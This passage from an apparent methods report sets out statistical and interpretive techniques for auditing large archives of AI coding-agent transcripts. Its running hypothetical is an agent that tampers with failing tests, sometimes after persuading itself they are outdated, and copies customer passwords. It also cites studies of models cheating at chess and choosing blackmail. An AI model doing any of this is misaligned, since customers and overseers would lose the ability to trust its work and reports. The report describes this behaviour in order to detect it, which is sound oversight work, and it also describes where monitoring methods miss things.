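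Forgetting the weights can distort an estimate much more than this. Mohl and colleagues divided agent transcripts by whether a scanner, a language model looking for a particular flaw, had flagged them, and then read a far larger share of the flagged ones. For one type of flaw, the transcripts they read included 20 real cases, and the scanner had caught 14 of them, or 70 percent. After weighting, the estimate fell to 25 percent, because the six missed cases represented many more unread transcripts than the 14 caught ones.

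Some episodes may be too important to risk missing in a sample. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, and to keep those items out of the sample. If the agent had administrator rights over a payment system in 20 episodes, an auditor who can read 300 episodes should read all 20 and sample the other 280 from the rest.

### Drawing in proportion to stakes

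Dividing episodes into strata becomes awkward when there are more than a few levels of permission. The auditor can instead score each episode by its stakes and sample episodes with probability proportional to their scores. Financial auditors have long done this with money, using a method called monetary-unit sampling. Under the FRC standard, an auditor may treat each pound in an account as the sampling unit, pick pounds at random, and examine the invoices or balances that contain them. A £10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be picked as a £100 one. The auditor's conclusions are stated as amounts of money.

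For the coding agent, the equivalent of a pound might be the right to change one code repository. Suppose an ordinary episode gives the agent access to one repository and a high-permission episode gives it access to 19. There are then 190,000 units of access, half of them in high-permission episodes, so 300 draws will yield about 150 episodes of each kind. Suppose 18 of the high-permission episodes and 5 of the ordinary ones contain tampered tests. Because episodes were drawn in proportion to their access, the unweighted fraction 23/300 estimates that 7.7 percent of all access was in episodes with tampered tests.

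That is not the share of episodes, which needs weights. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, build their estimates from a ratio that works for any such scheme. In its simplest form, which returns each episode to the pool after a draw, the estimate is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_t}{q_t}\, f_t$$

Here *f* is 1 if the episode contains the behavior and 0 if it does not, *q* is the chance that a draw selects the episode, and π is how much the episode should count in the final average. Each draw selects an episode with probability *q* and weights it by π/*q*, so the episode contributes π on average, which removes the bias. To estimate the share of episodes that contain the behavior, π is 1/100,000 for each episode. High-permission episodes have *q* = 1/10,000 and a weight of 0.1, and ordinary ones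 have *q* = 1/190,000 and a weight of 1.9. The estimate is (18 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9)/300, or 3.8 percent.

Five ordinary episodes account for most of that total, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. Drawing by stakes is therefore better suited to estimating how much of the total stakes a behavior affects than how common it is, which it estimates poorly. In the simulated financial audits of Shekhar and colleagues, drawing transactions in proportion to their value gave narrower intervals than drawing them uniformly, especially when a few transactions held most of the money.

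Shekhar and colleagues assume that a company can lose at most the recorded value of a sale, but an agent can do more harm than the stakes assigned to an episode beforehand would suggest. For example, an agent with access to one repository might find a password there that opens 50 others, and the episode would still count as low-stakes. Every episode should therefore have a reasonable chance of selection, and none should have stakes of zero, because the auditor could then never select it.

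### Why ten runs of one task count for less than ten readings

Agents often attempt the same task many times, and those attempts tend to go the same way. If a badly written test leads the agent to cheat in one run, the agent will probably cheat in the next run too. A second transcript from the same task therefore adds less information than an episode from a different task would, although the auditor doesn't have to learn the customer's code again to read it.

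The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation that lies between tasks. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always turn out the same. The average of *m* runs with variance σ² and correlation ρ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, measures how much clustering increases the variance compared with independent readings. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the auditor reads ten runs of each of 30 randomly chosen tasks. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 readings give about as much precision as 300/3.7 = 81 independent ones. The auditor would do better to draw 300 episodes separately, unless reading runs of the same task together cuts the time per transcript by almost three quarters.

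More runs of the same tasks would help little. As *m* grows, the value of one task approaches 1/ρ independent readings, which is 3.3 here, so 30 tasks can never be worth more than 100 independent readings. Measured correlations can be this high or higher, though the available figures come from repeated answers by language models, not from agent runs. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers to repeated prompts had a correlation of 0.26 and were worth 407 independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models judged the same item ten times, so the ten judgments were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

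The design effect matters when the auditor samples whole tasks or wants to estimate the rate for tasks outside the archive. If the auditor draws 300 episodes one by one from the full list and wants to know only the rate in that list, the earlier formulas hold however alike the runs are. But if all 100,000 episodes came from 40 tasks, an auditor who read every one would still have considerable doubt about how the agent would handle a new task.

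Kaur warns against putting 81 into the formula for an exact bound, because the design effect corrects a variance and 81 is not an actual count of independent readings. It is better to use a model in which each task has its own rate, such as the beta-binomial. For 300 clean readings from 30 tasks, with ρ at 0.3, that model gives a bound of about 2.3 percent, while the exact formula with 81 gives 3.6 percent. Both are well above the 1 percent that the auditor would report if they ignored the clustering.

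Reports often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The exact interval is 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

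### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of readings in advance. In practice, an auditor who has found no cases in the first 149 episodes may be tempted to stop there, since that is enough to claim a rate below 2 percent. If one case has turned up by then, the auditor may instead continue to the 236th episode, where a single case still supports that claim.

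Suppose the true rate is exactly 2 percent, so the claim is false. The chance of no cases in the first 149 readings is 4.9 percent. The chance of one case in the first 149 and none in the next 87 is 2.6 percent. An auditor who follows this plan therefore makes the false claim 7.5 percent of the time, although each calculation on its own limited the error to 5 percent. Every further chance to stop on a good result raises the error rate.

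An auditor who wants to check the estimate after every transcript and stop for any reason can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain the true rate. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs one for a finite list read in random order, which is the auditor's situation.

Before reading anything, the auditor assigns a prior probability to each possible number of affected episodes, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each transcript. The auditor divides each number's prior probability by its current probability and discards the number once this ratio reaches 20. For the true number, the ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next transcript always equals its current value. A nonnegative quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever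 reaching 20, so the auditor has at least a 95 percent chance of never discarding the true number.

For an auditor who has found nothing after *n* readings, and one convenient family of priors, the surviving rates are those for which

$$(1-p)^n > \frac{b}{20\,(b+n)}$$

where a larger *b* means that the auditor expected a lower rate. With *b* = 100, an expected rate of about 1 percent, 300 clean readings give a bound of 1.45 percent. With *b* = 1, which treats all rates as equally likely, the bound is 2.9 percent. The fixed-size bound was 0.99 percent, so the freedom to stop at any time has a price, and a poor guess raises it. But a poor guess doesn't make the bound invalid, as long as the auditor settles on *b* before reading. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to failures of types that testers have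 not yet seen.

### When random reading is worth its cost

Few methods do better than random reading when a behavior occurs in at least a few percent of episodes. Reading three hundred episodes gives a tolerably good estimate of how often it occurs, and the auditor needs no theory about where to look. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas stress that the only randomness in their method is the order of reading, and that it assumes nothing about the list of episodes. So the bounds hold even if the agent behaves in ways nobody expected, a case in which searching for known warning signs fails.

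Random sampling also persuades people who do not trust whoever chooses the sample. Shekhar and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows which transactions are wrong and wants to convince an observer of the total while revealing as few transactions as possible. If the oracle picks them by a fixed rule, the observer has reason to doubt the total until the revealed transactions cover almost all the money, so even the oracle has to choose at random. A company that hands an auditor its own selection of 300 transcripts is in a weaker position than the oracle, however well it chose them.

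Random reading wastes auditors' time when the behavior is rare and easy to recognize. A text search of the whole archive for customers' passwords might take minutes and find most of the 50 episodes that contain a copied one. Mohl and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw to test their scanners on. If a flaw appeared in 10 percent of transcripts, they would have had to read about 1,000 random ones to find that many. They therefore read many flagged transcripts, and even then they struggled to find 100 cases.

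Additional readings also become less useful quickly. The first 100 clean readings bring the upper bound down to 3 percent, and the next 200 only bring it down to 1 percent. An auditor who is mainly worried about rare, serious acts could reasonably stop the random sample at 100 and spend the other 200 readings on episodes chosen for a reason. An auditor who mainly wants to know how often the agent tampers with tests loses more by stopping at 100. Four cases in 100 readings put the rate between 1.1 and 9.9 percent, while 12 in 300 narrow it to between 2.1 and 6.9 percent.

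## Selecting the moments where the agent's choice matters most

An auditor who stops the random sample at 100 episodes has time for 200 more readings, or about 100 hours. The auditor could use that time to look for moments when the agent's choice of action made a large difference, and read only the passage around each. If a transcript has 400 messages and a passage has 40, 100 hours would cover about 2,000 passages. The hard part is finding the right passages. For agents that play games, researchers have found them using Q-values. Language-model agents usually have no Q-values, so the auditor has to rerun parts of episodes or rely on rules about which actions are dangerous.

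### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir tested on Ms. Pac-Man, scores each state by the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

At the junction where going right was worth 750 points and going left 0, the importance is 750. In the empty corridor, with Q-values of 600 and 590, it is 10.

The program runs the agent through 50 games and keeps a list of at most five clips. At each step it computes the importance of the current state. It adds states until the list is full, then adds a new one only if it is more important than the least important entry, which it replaces. Each clip shows 40 states (29 before the important one, the state itself and 10 after it), because a single frame would mean little to a viewer.

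After adding a clip, the program skips the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap, which can make it miss a more important state. If a state with an importance of 30 enters the list early on and one with an importance of 750 follows 20 steps later, the program skips the second, and the clip of the first ends before reaching it. Amir and Amir processed games as the agent played them to save time and memory, but the method also works on stored records. An auditor with an archive can avoid the problem by ranking all the states first.

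A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps near-identical scenes from filling the list. It compares each new state with the most similar entry and replaces that entry if the new state is more important. Suppose a full list holds two escapes from ghosts, with importances of 700 and 720, and one power pellet, with an importance of 300. If a third escape has an importance of 650, the basic version drops the power pellet to make room for it. The variant compares the new escape with one of the earlier escapes, which is more important, and leaves the list unchanged.

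The variant needs a measure of similarity. This was easy to define in Pac-Man, where seven numbers described each state, but it is much harder to define for transcripts. Pac-Man clips are also easier to follow because one frame shows the whole maze, while a message in a coding transcript may depend on a file the agent opened 200 messages earlier.

### The two Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. People recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the better agent. Every participant saw every type of summary tested.

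The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with five clips drawn at random and with the first five clips of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12.09 times as high as with the first five clips. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, these odds ratios mean being right 70 and 92 percent of the time, respectively.

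The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when participants compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and the strongest differed so much that random clips were enough to distinguish them.

First clips were particularly misleading for that last pair, which should have been the easiest. Participants often described the best agent as reckless, and Amir and Amir suspect it took more risks early in the game. By default, a busy reader starts at the beginning and stops when time runs out. An auditor who reads the opening of each coding transcript will mostly see the agent looking through files.

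The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced the first clips with the diversity variant. When participants compared the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the variant as with basic HIGHLIGHTS. Many participants mentioned a clip of a ghost catching the 200-game agent. The two versions did about equally well on the other two pairs. Both beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for the variant, and this time the advantage held for all three pairs.

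Participants' confidence did not track their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their choices. When they compared the weakest agent with the strongest, the diverse clips made them more confident than the basic ones without making them significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out. Auditors could easily make the same mistake, so they should test their understanding, for example by predicting what the agent does in transcripts they haven't read.

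### Critical states

A fixed budget forces a summary to contain five clips whether the agent faced two important moments or two hundred. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a threshold instead. They call a state critical if its best action is better than its average action by more than some amount *t*:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) > t$$

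where |*A*| is the number of actions. If no Q-values are available but the policy assigns a probability to each action, a state can instead count as critical when the entropy of those probabilities is low:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) < t$$

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it is equally likely to take any of them. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, a 2024 paper on what agents learn to value, uses entropy because its method produces no Q-values. The entropy test makes sense only for an agent that acts at random when the choice doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to do this by rewarding randomness, but still found the version based on Q-values more reliable.

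Huang and colleagues tried the idea on two policies for steering a simulated car on a highway, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first had learned to handle. They ran each policy for 10,000 steps, sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten clusters, and took the most critical state from each cluster.

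Sixty people saw either these ten critical states, a set of random states, or one minute of driving. They then said whether they would take the wheel in various situations. Those who had seen the critical states said they would take over significantly more often from the worse policy, and the other two groups did not. Their answers about how much they trusted each policy showed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant. This is encouraging for auditors, who would have learned little from the two crash rates.

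An earlier study with 72 people used sets of critical states from the video game Pong that Huang and colleagues had assembled by hand, some with a deliberate error. When the agent took the wrong action in a critical state, people's trust fell sharply. Their trust ratings did not fall when the set omitted a critical state, even though the omission suggested that the agent didn't realize it had to move for balls coming from above. People were slightly more inclined to take over from the agent in that case, but the evidence for that was weak. People seem to notice a bad action in a summary much more easily than a missing situation. Before looking at the selected moments, an auditor could list the points where a careful engineer would slow down, such as before deleting customer data, and then check whether the selection includes them.

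### Choosing the gap to fit the question

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose the coding agent faces two decisions, each with three possible actions. In the first, it has to update a customer's database, and two actions are sound but the third would wipe the data. In the second, it has to fix the login flaw, and only one of the three repairs works properly.

| Decision | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
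|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the database | 10, 9, −50 | 60 | 20.3 | 1 |
| Choosing a repair | 10, 2, 1 | 9 | 5.7 | 8 |

The best-to-worst gap ranks the database first by a wide margin, while the best-to-second-best gap ranks the repair first. An auditor advising on whether the agent should have access to live databases needs the best-to-worst gap, because it identifies the moments when a mistake would do the most damage. The best-to-second-best gap is more useful for judging competence because it identifies moments when only one action is acceptable. A correct choice there is better evidence of skill than one at the database, where an agent that picked at random would still avoid disaster two times out of three.

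Neither gap shows whether the agent made a mistake. To check, the auditor can subtract the Q-value of the action the agent took from the Q-value of the best action. Amir and Amir mention this difference, called regret, as a possible refinement. If the agent wiped the database, its regret would be 60. But an agent that always takes the action with its highest Q-value has zero regret by its own estimates, however badly it behaves, so the auditor needs Q-values from another source to find its mistakes.

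All of these scores are weaker because they depend on the agent's own estimates. A self-driving car that never learned to stop at red lights would give braking and not braking similar Q-values, so red lights would never appear in its summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognize important states, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. The review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that such estimates are hard to compare between agents. An agent trained with rewards ten times as large as another's would have gaps between Q-values about ten times as large. A developer could also distort the estimates deliberately.

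The number of possible actions also affects the ranking. A coding agent with a command line can nearly always type something disastrous, so the gap between its best and worst actions would be large at almost every step, and the ranking would mostly reflect its permissions. Comparing the best action with the average instead can hide a rare disastrous one. If 99 of 100 actions are worth 10 and the last is worth −50, the best action is only 0.6 above the average. One remedy is to count only actions the agent has a reasonable chance of taking.

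Like the results of any search, moments picked for their importance don't show how often something happens. They also don't necessarily show what the agent is trying to achieve, as *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

### Rerunning an agent from a chosen point

A Q-value is an average over possible futures, so an auditor can estimate it by letting the agent continue many times from the same point. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses this method on partly completed runs of language-model agents, sampling complete continuations to estimate the chance of success.

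Suppose the auditor stops a coding episode just after the third failed test and has the agent finish it 100 times. The agent tampers with the test in 15 of those continuations. The auditor then does the same from one step later, just after the agent writes that the test is probably out of date, and the agent tampers in 70 of 100. That remark, or the thinking behind it, made tampering much more likely, so an auditor who read only the edit to the test file would have missed the moment of decision.

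Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed the method on written reasoning about mathematics. They took ten hard problems that a model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. At every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. Their score is

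$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of final answers when sentence *S* stays in place, and *p*(*A*′) is the distribution when the model replaces it with a new sentence *T*. The condition *T* ≉ *S* keeps only the runs in which *T* differs in meaning from *S*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome like tampering, the difference between 15 and 70 percent is easier to read.

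Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had scored calculations higher. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be inevitable once the model has settled on a plan. Similarly, the edit that disables a test may follow almost automatically from something the agent wrote 20 messages earlier.

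Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may write it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. They studied a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, using 20 reasoning traces from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An auditor who quoted a line about survival as the model's motive would probably have been wrong. Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had little effect. Replacements sampled from the model had larger and more consistent effects, so it is better to let the agent generate the alternatives.

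In preliminary work, Gerson and Aditya have since applied resampling to models' actions, using only the models' public interfaces to study why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games such as chess. Other methods change what the agent sees. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results and replays the run from there. An auditor could do the same to check whether a misleading comment in a customer's file led the coding agent to tamper with a test.

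### Which step gets the blame

Rerunning from a step also reruns everything after it, which makes it easy to blame the wrong step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a four-step run. The first and third steps are coin flips that affect nothing. The second is a coin flip that decides what information the agent retrieves, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the second step's result 90 percent of the time. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth results.

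Suppose both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. Rerunning from the second step gives an average outcome of 0.5, because the retrieval is a fresh coin flip. Rerunning from the first step also gives 0.5, because those runs repeat the retrieval. Comparing these averages with the observed outcome makes the irrelevant first step look as responsible as the decisive second step.

Comparing neighboring points avoids this. The average outcome is 0.5 before the first and second steps, 0.95 before the third and fourth, and 1 at the end. The four steps therefore contributed 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. Bogdan and colleagues' score makes this kind of comparison, using runs from just before a sentence and runs from just after it.

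In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes blaming the last step at which trying again still detectably changes the outcome. In the four-step run, that is the tool call. Mahale instead reruns each step while reusing the original random numbers for everything after it, and usually blames the retrieval. The two rules disagreed in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule finds the last chance to prevent the outcome and Mahale's finds the choice that made the difference. An auditor's report should state which of these it identifies.

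Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes, such as writing a faulty command and then skipping the check that would have caught it. Changing either one would have prevented the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah splits the credit with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of holding the other steps fixed or leaving them free. In a simulated failure with two equal causes, the method assigned them credit of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated these methods only on simulated examples with known answers, and the paper did not cover real tools with side effects.

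A more serious problem for auditors is that resampling gives a score of zero to any step where the agent would do the same thing every time, because rerunning the step changes nothing. Mahale notes that this zero is a missing measurement, not evidence that the step had no influence. An agent that *always* deletes a test after three failures would score zero at the deletion, although an audit should find exactly this sort of habit.

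### Restoring the agent's surroundings

To continue an episode from the middle, the auditor needs the files, running programs and outside services as they were at that moment. The conversation is easy to restore by cutting it off at the right message. Changes to the outside world are harder to undo, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats them as only partly reversible. If the agent emailed customers in the original episode, the reruns need a simulated mail server, because 100 reruns may otherwise send each customer 100 more emails.

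A restored copy of an environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state, continued it with a fixed script, and compared the result with the original run. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

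Only a comparison with the original run exposed the fault. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another and the final grades never differed, so comparing copies or grades would have missed it. An auditor who only wants to know how often the agent tampers doesn't need exact agreement and can accept different random failures, but someone has to check that they occur at the right rate.

The auditor of the 100,000 episodes probably has only transcripts, not snapshots. Replaying the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the customer's repository may rebuild the state, if the repository and its outside services are still available. Resending a single request to the model without running any tools takes less work. Dreadnode's documentation for its agent-testing software recommends this for checking how much the agent's choice varies at one decision point. It doesn't show where the other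 choices would lead. The auditor needs the exact request, including the company's instructions to the model, and access to the same version of the model.

### Rules about actions that cannot be undone

An auditor can also select moments by searching for actions that would be hard to reverse, which doesn't require estimating any values. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0, which includes read-only calls, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. It counts a change as fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state completely, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Copying a password to an outside server is therefore not fully restorable, even if there is a backup.

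Of the 536 tools classified, 62 percent were in R0 and 21 percent in R4. The class can depend on the details of the call, since the same database tool can read a table or erase it. Even a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can trigger a function that changes something. The system puts calls it doesn't recognize in R4.

Assigning the classes takes a good deal of judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original list, and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. *POLAR* (2026) uses a graded score instead of classes. An action scores highest if it has an exact inverse, lower if another action can partly make up for it, and zero if its effect is irreversible or external.

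The rules also need to account for the agent's earlier actions. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple distinction between reading and writing caught 18 of the 29. They caught all 29 with a version that treated any outgoing call as R4 once the agent had read some data, unless the destination was on an approved list. This version caught the other 11 only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak information.

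For the coding agent, such rules would pick out the copied passwords but could easily miss the tampered tests. Version control keeps the old test file, so the edit is easy to undo, and its harm comes from nobody noticing it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use a rule that would be more likely to catch it. They train coding agents by rerunning up to four steps of each episode, which they choose with the score

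$$\text{score}(t) = \mathcal{H}_t\,(1 + \lambda\,\text{type}(a_t))$$

where 𝓗 is the agent's uncertainty about its action, measured by entropy, and λ sets the weight of the action's type. The type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file.

This score favors high entropy, while Huang and colleagues look for low entropy. Huang's agents were trained to act randomly whenever the choice didn't matter, so certainty was a sign of importance. A language model, however, may be certain about something trivial, such as opening the file named in its instructions. Li and colleagues also need steps where the agent might have done something else, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare. An auditor who uses their score will therefore miss the agent's firm habits, as would an auditor who uses resampling.

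### What each method costs

Rerunning every step of an episode takes a lot of compute. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the length of the full solution, could take about 30 million tokens per solution.

| Method | Extra computing, in full runs | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
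| Rules about irreversible actions | Almost none | Tool calls with their details |
| Resending all 50 requests 20 times | 20 (no tools run) | Exact requests and the model |
| One continuation from every step | 25 | The model and a restorable environment |
| 20 continuations from each of 4 steps | 40 | The model and a restorable environment |
| 100 continuations from every step | 2,500 | The model and a restorable environment |

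Applying the last method to 300 episodes would take as much computing as running 750,000 new episodes, more than seven times the number in the archive. Restoring the environment adds comparatively little. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two existing systems that took about a second to save an agent's environment and about half a second to restore it. Copying the files and replaying the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

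Running fewer continuations makes the estimates less precise. With 100 continuations on each side of a step, a change in the tampering rate from around 50 percent has to exceed about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. With 20 on each side, it has to exceed about 31 points. If the auditor tests all 50 steps at the usual 5 percent level, two or three would appear significant by chance alone.

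A single continuation from a step gives almost no information about that step, but combining results from many similar steps can show something about steps of that kind. Macar and colleagues used this approach to study how a model screened job applicants. They collected 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Li and colleagues also use one continuation per chosen step. Over 24,000 training runs, their method took 321 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 188 for ordinary training. That is about 20 extra seconds per run, though the model was fairly small.

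Rules take little enough compute to run on all 100,000 episodes, but they may flag too many moments. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, the version that caught all 29 attack actions also flagged an average of 1.6 actions in each harmless run. At that rate, the archive would yield about 157,000 flagged moments, and the auditor has time for 2,000. The auditor could read every flagged action of the most dangerous kinds, such as sending credentials to an unknown server, and a random sample of the rest.

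When a passage looks bad, such as one where the agent deletes a test, the auditor can resend the request that produced it 20 times, which costs less than half as much as one full run. If the agent deletes the test in 19 of the 20 replies, it probably does so in similar situations, and the auditor should look for other episodes like it. If it deletes the test once or not at all, the original deletion was more likely a rare slip. Full continuations are most useful for the cases in between, where an earlier step may have influenced the agent's choice.

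## Choosing examples that let a reader predict an agent or compare two

Suppose the auditor now has several dozen passages in which the coding agent faced a failing test. The customers reading the audit want to know what the agent would do with their own code, and they will look at perhaps six passages. A good set lets them predict what the agent would do in cases they haven't seen, as textbook examples help a student solve new problems. The six most alarming passages may be a poor choice for this.

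Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state this goal as

$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\,\pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

*T* is again the set of examples and *k* is its size. *M* is a model of how the reader generalizes, π̂ is the policy the reader would expect after seeing *T*, and π* is the agent's real policy. ρ measures how well π̂ matches π*, for example by the share of unseen states in which the reader correctly predicts the agent's action. A program can search for the best *T* once someone has supplied *M*, but supplying *M* requires guessing how people generalize from examples.

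### Readers who infer goals and readers who match cases

A passenger whose self-driving car brakes to let another car in may conclude that it puts safety before speed, and expect it to be cautious elsewhere too. Working backward from behavior to the goals that would explain it is called inverse reinforcement learning. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, an earlier paper than the one on critical states, chose examples for readers who reason this way. They assumed that the reader knows which features the car cares about, such as its distance from other cars, but not the weights θ that it gives them. The reader updates a prior belief about θ after seeing the car's paths ξ:

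$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\ldots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

At each step, the program picks the traffic situation that most raises the probability of the true weights. It would not pick an empty highway, because cautious and aggressive cars drive alike there.

Other readers may expect the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar case they have seen, without thinking about its goals. This is a form of imitation learning. These readers need examples from every kind of situation they will be asked about.

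A reader who wants to predict one agent can need quite different examples from a reader who wants to compare two. Suppose the coding agent repairs the code if an honest repair takes at most 20 steps, and edits the test if it would take longer.

| Kind of job | Steps for an honest repair | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a report | 1 to 4 | Repairs the code |
| Login flaw | 5 to 20 | Repairs the code |
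| Wrong total in a report | 21 to 49 | Edits the test |
| Upgrade of the accounts database | 50 to 80 | Edits the test |

If a reader already suspects that the agent has a cutoff in the number of steps, and thinks every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely, two examples are enough. One is a 20-step login flaw that the agent repaired, and the other is a 21-step report error where it edited the test. Only a cutoff of 20 fits both, so this reader can predict what the agent will do on every job in the table and on any new kind of job.

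The same two examples would mislead a reader who matches cases by the files involved. This reader would expect the agent to edit the test for a typo in a report, as it did for the other report error. They would also expect it to repair the code for a database upgrade, as it did for the login flaw, since both involve customer accounts. Both predictions are wrong. This reader needs one ordinary example of each kind of job, say with repairs of 3, 10, 40 and 65 steps. But with only those four examples, the first reader would have 30 possible cutoffs, from 10 to 39 steps, and couldn't predict what the agent would do with a new kind of job that takes 25 steps. An auditor who doesn't know which reader to expect could show all six examples.

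### What people did with the examples

Real people would hardly notice that one repair took one step longer than another, so Huang and colleagues compared an exact reader with more forgiving ones. The exact reader rules out any weights under which the car's path would not have been the best, and the program needed to select only one example for it. A forgiving reader keeps any weights that would have produced a similar-looking path, so it needs more examples.

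Huang and colleagues tested the selections on 161 people, who then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. The best of the five forgiving models led to significantly better answers than the exact model did, though this comparison is somewhat biased in that model's favor because they chose it after seeing the results. The number of examples shown had almost no correlation with performance. Even the best selection did not significantly outperform eight situations drawn at random.

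The reason was one-sided examples. Most situations in the simulator allowed two strategies, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. People who had seen only one of the two did worse on the other than people who had seen neither, because they assumed the car always behaved as in the example. When Huang and colleagues added examples until every strategy appeared, the selection did beat random situations, though the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

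The most striking passages auditors find tend to show misconduct, so choosing examples because they are striking can seriously mislead customers. Customers who see three cases of test tampering, and none in which the agent was equally stuck but repaired the code, will probably expect tampering whenever a test fails. Each example of tampering needs a counterpart from a similar situation.

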